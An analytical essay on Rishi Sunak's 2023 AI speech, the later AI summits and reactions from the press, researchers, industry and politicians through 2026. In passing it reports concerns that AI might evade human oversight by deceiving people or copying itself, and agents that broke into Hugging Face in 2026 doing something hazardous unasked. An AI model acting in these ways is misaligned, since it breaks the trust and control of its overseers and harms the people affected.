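The summit differed from the speech in other respects. Sunak's examples of "AI for good" were faster paperwork and self-driving cars, while the summit's were a panel on education and an £80 million programme, with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others, to support responsible AI in Africa. Participants also wanted to tackle existing harms as energetically as future ones. The Chair's Summary attributes that view to Sunak's speech too, but he didn't express it there. The closest he came was promising that the institute would explore "all the risks", so officials seem to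 have interpreted the speech in light of the summit's conclusion.

On the summit's second day, Michelle Donelan called loss of control the biggest concern about AI, according to The Independent's *Watch live as world leaders gather for second day of AI summit* (2023). A week earlier, in his speech, Sunak had put it among the "most unlikely" cases. The statements are compatible, because the worst outcome may deserve the most concern even if it is unlikely, but a listener could reasonably have thought that the government had become more alarmed.

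Sunak had no control over what the US government did that week. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report on their most powerful models. The order was too long and detailed for officials to have written it in the four days after the speech. The United States, where most of the companies were based, was using legal power over them, which Sunak had just declined to do.

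Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London on 1 November, while delegates were meeting at Bletchley. She wanted governments to address the full range of AI's dangers, and she used the word "existential" differently from Sunak. She suggested that the harm already feels existential to an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, or to a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit images. She also announced an American AI safety institute.

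The next day Sunak described setting up the two institutes as a decision he had taken "along with" Harris. The summit may well have influenced the timing, because Harris would have wanted something to announce there. There is no public evidence that his speech prompted the policy.

### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

South Korea and France agreed at Bletchley to host the next two summits, and Sunak expected both in 2024. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit that May, which stayed closest to his priorities. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, promised to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits. Ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their safety institutes. Ministers were more specific about loss of control than they had been at Bletchley, and wrote that AI might evade human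 oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. China took part but did not sign their statement. South Korea added innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety.

The promise about limits had some effect. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, though most such measures were still voluntary.

The French summit slipped to February 2025, and its hosts called it the AI Action Summit. The new name reflected a change in content. The final statement was mostly about access to AI, its energy use and its effects on work. About 60 countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government, by then Labour, had two complaints, that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and that it did not deal properly with national security, the second of which Sunak could also have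 made.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible, wrote in a foreword to Bengio's 2026 report that for India and other developing countries, safety was closely tied to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. He also mentioned testing and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but his starting point was different from Sunak's. It was a natural one for a country that mainly feared being left behind.

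By 2026, the report covered more of the speech's agenda than the summits did. That year's edition has sections on cyber-attacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, which were most of the risks Sunak had listed. In the British foreword, Kanishka Narayan praised what AI was doing for economies, public services and science and looked forward to the Delhi summit, but he named no dangers.

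## How the press, researchers, industry and politicians responded

Most reporters covering the speech mentioned that the prime minister had talked about human extinction, declined to rush into regulation and announced a new institute, but they disagreed about which was the main story.

### The same speech in different headlines

General-interest British outlets mostly led with the danger. Cooke (2023) wrote the most alarmed report, *Sunak issues terrifying AI warning over risk of 'EXTINCTION'*, which GB News published at 10.15, about when Sunak finished taking questions. The Press Association, the national news agency, also began with extinction, in a story that LBC carried. HuffPost UK's *Humanity Could 'Lose Control' Of Artificial Intelligence, Warns Rishi Sunak* led with the loss of control. The BBC's report, which the Fijian broadcaster FBC News reprinted as *Rishi Sunak says AI has threats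 and risks* (2023), opened with chemical and biological weapons and then described a worst case in which nobody could switch AI off.

Outlets with business or foreign readers were more interested in policy. City AM, a London business newspaper, and the Associated Press, an American news agency, both led with Sunak's refusal to rush into regulation. Reuters led with the institute in a two-sentence bulletin by James and Schomberg. Its second story, *UK's Sunak says governments, not companies, should assess AI risks*, led with the argument for having an institute. *UK will tackle ‘dangers and fears’ of AI*, by Davies (2023) for Euronews, included both the dangers and the reluctance to regulate in its headline, which was probably the fairest summary of the speech.

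Nine stories are too few to show that a paper's readership determined what its story led with. The press release may have mattered as much, because the extracts reporters received in advance mentioned dangers but not the institute or regulation.

Reporters conveyed Sunak's claims more accurately than how sure he was of them. HuffPost UK quoted his sentence on losing control of AI but dropped its opening words, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", without marking the cut. The BBC, City AM and GB News attributed to Sunak himself the line that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though he was quoting the Statement on AI Risk. The Press Association did the same at the start of its report, but later included his attribution of the words to hundreds of AI experts. The Press Association, HuffPost UK and the BBC also reported his advice not to lose sleep over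 the risk.

In the government's published text, Sunak warned that terrorists could use AI to spread "fear and destruction", but the BBC, HuffPost UK and the Press Association all quoted him as saying "fear and disruption". The three may have shared one reporter's notes, so they can't be counted as three independent sources. If Sunak did say "disruption", the warning his audience heard was milder than the published one, and closer to what his officials had written about terrorism.

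In the Spectator, a conservative weekly, Heale treated the speech mainly as politics. His phrase "Dr Doom" played on "Dr Death", a scientist's nickname for Sunak during Covid. He contrasted the speech with Boris Johnson's cheerfulness about technology and reported that some in Downing Street hoped Sunak's fluency on AI would win votes. He also quoted James Phillips, who had written about the AI taskforce in the same magazine. Phillips was sceptical because the Vaccine Taskforce, on which it was modelled, had a goal that everyone understood, whereas governments did not even agree that AI was a big risk.

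### What researchers said

The fullest record of scientists' views is the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, which collects more than 20 comments on the speech and the discussion paper. The centre gathers comments for journalists, so this was not a survey. Only seven contributors answered its request to declare their interests. One of them, Stuart Armstrong, used his comment to promote the progress of his own company, Aligned AI.

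Hardly anyone who responded objected to the AI Safety Institute. Natasha McCarthy, associate director for policy at the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the institute and the summit on the academy's behalf. She wanted the government to deal with the risks AI already posed as well as longer-term ones, and thought it could learn from how engineers accredit practitioners and study accidents.

Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering at Oxford, argued in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023) that thinking about long-term risks without data would achieve little, because extrapolation often gives results no better than chance. He suggested instead studying the dangerous behaviour of driverless taxis in San Francisco, independently of the companies that ran them. He thought regulation might be necessary if the companies refused to share their data.

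Tarassenko was right that extrapolating a trend beyond its data can go badly wrong. But a government that declines to think about the long term is also forecasting that future models will be much like current ones. That forecast has done badly in cyber-security, where British officials' cautious estimates from 2023 and 2024 soon looked too low. Tarassenko's proposal to collect accident data is better than his argument against looking ahead, though such data would reveal more about frequent failures than about a disaster that has never happened.

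Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, dismissed the existential threat on technical grounds. Some researchers feared that language models might acquire dangerous abilities without warning as they grew. He and his colleagues had studied these apparently "emergent" abilities and attributed them to memory, skill with language, and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the user's request. On this account, models have no hidden ability to reason, and users largely control the results through their requests. He concluded that companies could deploy such models without worrying about "latent hazardous abilities".

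That conclusion went well beyond the finding, which concerned the models of the time. He also predicted that size alone was unlikely to produce reasoning. That may still be true, because developers have since improved their models in ways besides making them larger. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did something hazardous that nobody had asked for, so his reassurance now looks mistaken.

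Matthias Holweg, who teaches operations management at Oxford, called existential fears misplaced, partly because he saw no credible path to sentient AI, but the government's argument doesn't depend on sentience. He was more persuasive about economics. He expected companies to build to a single global standard, which he thought the European Union was more likely than Britain to set.

People who worked on catastrophic risks were more favourable, but still had criticisms. Nicole Wheeler, a Birmingham microbiologist, told the Science Media Centre that the risks in the discussion paper were not over-hyped. The paper had cited a report she co-wrote on AI and biological attacks. She said governments could not wait for evidence of harm, especially from open-source models, which nobody can withdraw after release. But she thought specialised biological models were currently more dangerous than the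 general models the government was worried about.

Häberli (2023) posted the text of the speech that morning, with his own highlights, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about catastrophic AI risk. The post, *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, received a score of 108 from readers' votes. That suggests interest and probably approval, but the score doesn't show why people voted as they did.

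Wheeler also corrected Sunak's claim that only developers were testing the safety of AI, pointing out that companies hired outside testers too. Mike Cook, a computer scientist at King's College London, added that public bodies, campaign groups and research laboratories also did such work. Sunak would have been right to say that outsiders could test a model before its release only if the developer let them. Wheeler wanted external testing to be part of an approval process, which would have made it a requirement.

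The researchers disagreed more about Sunak's question of how to write laws for something nobody fully understands than about the institute. Tayyar Madabushi found the promise not to rush "comforting". Anthony Cohn of Leeds thought existential risks were not imminent, but said negotiations on international rules should start at once because they take so long to agree. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Sunak was too pessimistic about how much researchers already knew. He pointed out that Europe had passed rules on automated data processing in 1995 by deciding which values to protect rather than waiting to see what companies would invent.

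### Companies, unions and the politicians

On 25 October, the day before Sunak's speech, panellists at the Royal Society criticised the government's preparations for the summit. They included Ben Brooks, head of policy at the AI developer Stability AI, along with Gina Neff of Cambridge and two specialists in technology and human rights. Computer Weekly reported their remarks together with the speech, under a summary saying that experts thought there was "still" too much focus on catastrophe, but the panellists could not have been responding to what Sunak said.

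Brooks complained that the emphasis on the frontier reduced the discussion to "a small basket of speculative risks" and ignored everyday ones. He was most worried about competition, because the digital economy had ended up with one search engine and three or four cloud providers, and AI might concentrate business even further. His argument also served the interests of his employer, Stability AI, whose much larger competitors could more easily afford whatever tests the government devised. But the discussion paper also listed concentrated market power among the risks.

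The largest developers offered praise a week later, when the institute opened. ITPro reported that Amanda Brock of OpenUK, an advocate for smaller and more open projects, supported Sunak's caution about legislation but wanted the government to work more closely with open-source programmers.

Most businesses use AI rather than build it, and the CBI (2023), Britain's largest employers' group, is the best guide to what they wanted. It welcomed the promise not to rush, which counts against ITPro's claim that Sunak was defying business, but asked the government to show "equal vigour" in carrying out its March white paper. It estimated that adopting AI could bring a gain of £38 billion by 2030, or around 1.5% of the economy. The rules business users wanted were clear guidance from existing regulators on how to use AI safely. The CBI did not ask for a new law on the companies that build frontier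 models.

The unions were more hostile. In response to the speech, Andrew Pakes, deputy general secretary of Prospect, which represents engineers, scientists and other specialists, criticised the exclusion of workers and unions from the summit. He warned that AI threatened jobs and could worsen prejudice in recruitment and discipline. Mary Towers of the Trades Union Congress told the Morning Star, a left-wing daily, that employers were already using AI to help decide whom to hire and fire, and that Sunak had not mentioned this.

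Towers was right about the text, in which the word "jobs" appears twice, both times about jobs that AI would create. But Sunak did discuss the subject that day. The BBC reported him as saying that workers should think of AI as a "co-pilot" and that education would prepare them for change. The prepared speech mentions education only in passing, and this difference probably explains why two engineers in the Science Media Centre's collection disagreed about whether he had neglected it.

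In the same Morning Star article, Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a centre-left think tank, agreed that companies should not mark their own homework. But he wanted both a scientific body and well-funded regulators answerable to the public, and called the choice between regulation and growth a "false dichotomy".

Among politicians, Peter Kyle asked for the next steps on regulation, and Liz Truss objected to China's invitation. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said that week that ministers had to draw up AI rules faster than they had passed the Online Safety Bill, according to PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill*. That bill had taken years, with work beginning under David Cameron. Camrose worried that the technology would have "moved on" by the time any law on AI was ready. His point is compatible with Sunak's,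 because a government can start late and then move quickly, but Camrose identified a drawback of waiting that Sunak left out.

The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how well governments work, gave a balanced verdict. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill (2023) credited Sunak with wanting to establish the facts before choosing a policy, and with seeking an international answer to an international problem. Gill also thought Sunak was acting too soon, since Britain had not settled its own rules. He suspected that Sunak wanted a legacy before an election he might lose, but accepted that Sunak was sincere, because the summit would win few votes. A second comment from the institute warned that light regulation at home could reduce Britain's influence if the United States and the EU agreed on stricter rules.

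### Do extreme risks crowd out present harms?

Cook said that Sunak's "emotive claims" about terrorism, chemical weapons and extinction only distracted people from the risks AI already posed. Many of the speech's critics broadly agreed. Neff said that the concerns most people had were "not on the table" at the summit. At the panel the day before, she had named economic power as one of these concerns and warned that a few companies with advanced AI might come to dictate the terms of the economy.

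The speech and the government's papers give different impressions of how much attention present harms were getting:

| Harm | In the speech | In the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, disinformation, child sexual abuse | One sentence among the risks | Covered in detail |
| Bias | Half a sentence, on the institute's work | Covered among societal harms |
| Lost jobs | Only new jobs | Covered among societal harms |
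| Concentrated market power | Nothing | Listed as a risk |
| Environmental damage | Nothing | Very little |

Several researchers who had read the papers were relieved. Mittelstadt had expected "far-fetched long-term risks" and was relieved to find more on present ones, but he called the neglect of the environment a huge oversight. Gopal Ramchurn of Southampton thought the government was shifting its focus from existential risks to misuse. The discussion paper described its "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would deny people its benefits, rather than extinction.

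Sunak's speech left out harm by respectable organisations. He presented terrorists, criminals and possibly AI itself as threats, but mentioned employers, companies and government departments only as organisations that would use AI well. Michael Rovatsos of Edinburgh came close to this criticism when he complained that Sunak had covered "bad actors" but not the effects of systems already in use. The usual criticism, that Sunak talked about the future and ignored the present, isn't quite right, because he mentioned fraud and child sexual abuse, which were current crimes.

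Sunak had boasted that the government was using AI to clamp down on benefit fraud. Wheeler pointed out that software had falsely accused more than 30,000 people of benefit fraud in Michigan between 2013 and 2015, and around 400,000 in Australia between 2015 and 2019. People on low incomes are badly placed to contest a decision when nobody will explain how a program reached it. Sunak's reason for waiting to regulate was that nobody yet understood the technology, but that didn't apply to these systems, because they were much simpler than a frontier model and officials knew what had gone wrong.

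Kieran Zucker of Leeds also noticed that the government's analysis covered frontier AI, while several of the products Sunak praised were built for narrower tasks. Sunak was recommending wide adoption of these products, but his safety plan largely left them out. Organisations were already buying such products, and Zucker thought most of the same risks applied to them.

None of this proves that the warnings about extinction caused the neglect. Attention to extreme risks could crowd out attention to present harms only by using up something scarce, such as publicity, money or time in Parliament.

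It is doubtful that the speech's focus on extinction deprived its critics of publicity. Extinction dominated many headlines, but the speech also got critics on the air. Neff's diary for that day lists the BBC's Six O'Clock News, Radio 4 bulletins, Times Radio and a BBC podcast, and she used the attention to talk about skills and existing regulators. She would probably have had less airtime that day without the alarming speech.

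The argument about money is stronger, because few people can test advanced models and the taskforce concentrated on threats to public safety and global security. Rovatsos predicted that the institute would deal "quite narrowly" with national security, probably in close collaboration with the dominant companies. Much of this proved right in 2025, when Labour renamed the institute and dropped bias from its priorities. But Labour made that change more because of crime, security and relations with Washington than because of fear of extinction.

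Sunak proposed no law on extreme risks, so they took up none of Parliament's time. Discussing them may have done harm in another way, because he used uncertainty about future models to excuse the lack of rules for current ones.

Some critics suspected that the companies had chosen the subject. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, said that serious researchers, many of them women, had raised the alarm about AI for years, and that Sunak had become interested only when powerful men in technology did. Sunak partly confirmed this in 2026, when he said that the idea for the summit came from his meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in May 2023, and that he told his staff afterwards that they had to do something. The executives clearly influenced which dangers he noticed. Their influence doesn't show whether the dangers are real, but it is a good reason to invite people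 with other worries.

The two camps also shared some ground. Tarassenko thought that learning to contain today's risks would help with later ones, and Wheeler thought that governments were already behind on current harms and should avoid repeating the mistake with existential ones. An independent tester with good access to a model can check it for bias as well as for help with weapons. A government has to decide how to allocate its specialists, but it can both pass a law on automated hiring and test models for dangerous biology. On this evidence, the critics correctly identified what Sunak had left out, but their explanations for the omissions were less convincing.

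### Later judgements

Opinion of Sunak improved after the summit. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, judged its results to be near the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* called the summit a very good idea, well executed overall. Both had reservations about Sunak's interview of Elon Musk afterwards. Gill found Sunak oddly deferential and cited a Guardian column that described him as "more starry-eyed than a SpaceX telescope". By then the Financial Times was asking whether the Americans had upstaged Britain.

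Gill reached his verdict rather early. On the day of the speech, he said the test would be whether, in three years' time, Britain was at the forefront of an international network and secretariat, modelled on the climate panel, that set the global agenda. By October 2026, Britain shared the secretariat of Yoshua Bengio's report and had helped other countries set up testing institutes, but it was not setting the agenda. The United States had declined to back the latest report, and had briefly persuaded its companies to keep new models from the British institute. Gill had warned after Bletchley that Britain's influence might already have peaked, and that warning has proved more accurate than his headline.

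Sunak became more opposed to regulation after he left office. At the Bletchley summit he had said that binding requirements would probably be necessary. In November 2025 he told a Bloomberg columnist that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies were working well with the institute voluntarily. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, took this as a sign that his view of AI's risks had softened considerably. His new position was a retreat from what he had said at the summit, but it was close to the speech, which set out a permanent presumption in favour of innovation. His account of voluntary cooperation was also optimistic, since Google had released a leading model in March 2025 before the institute could test it.

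He sounded even more enthusiastic at the Delhi summit in February 2026. Business Standard's *Trust in AI will be 'won or lost' in public sector* (2026) reports that he told the audience the winners would be those who "adopt, adopt, adopt", and that governments would win or lose the public's trust in AI through the quality of public services. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026) records that he still defended having started with safety. His emphasis had changed but his views had not, since more than a third of the 2023 speech had been about opportunities.

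Sunak gave his fullest defence about 30 months after Bletchley, in a podcast with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, titled *AI's Mythos Moment*. He said that he had "got the balance right" and that the agreements had stood the test of time. He considered the most important to be that countries would develop the expertise to evaluate models independently of the companies. He also recalled an agreement that companies would share their models with the new institutes before release, though the Bletchley text had not committed any company to that. Four months after the podcast, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute, a request that a firmer agreement might have withstood.

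Sunak now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, so he has an interest in concluding that voluntary cooperation works. But he admitted that officials had doubted they could organise the summit in six months, and that he hadn't known until the end whether countries would agree. He also approved of Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model so that defenders could prepare.

Since taking office, Labour has been kinder to Sunak than it was in opposition. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, shared a stage with him in Delhi, and Hindustan Times' *India, UK bet on sovereignty to define the AI race* described Lammy as continuing the AI policy Sunak began. People who fear superintelligence have credited Sunak but asked for far more than he offered. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, praised the summit and the institute, then called for a ban on superintelligence.

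In October 2026 Breese found the government still struggling to agree on which AI risks its rules should address. But by 1 December the risk of losing control of AI, which Sunak had mentioned in a single sentence, had become central to policy. That day 10 Downing Street published a statement containing Andy Burnham's demand that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The statement also covered a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had apparently made possible. The department pays people's benefits, so an attack on it could affect everyday life.
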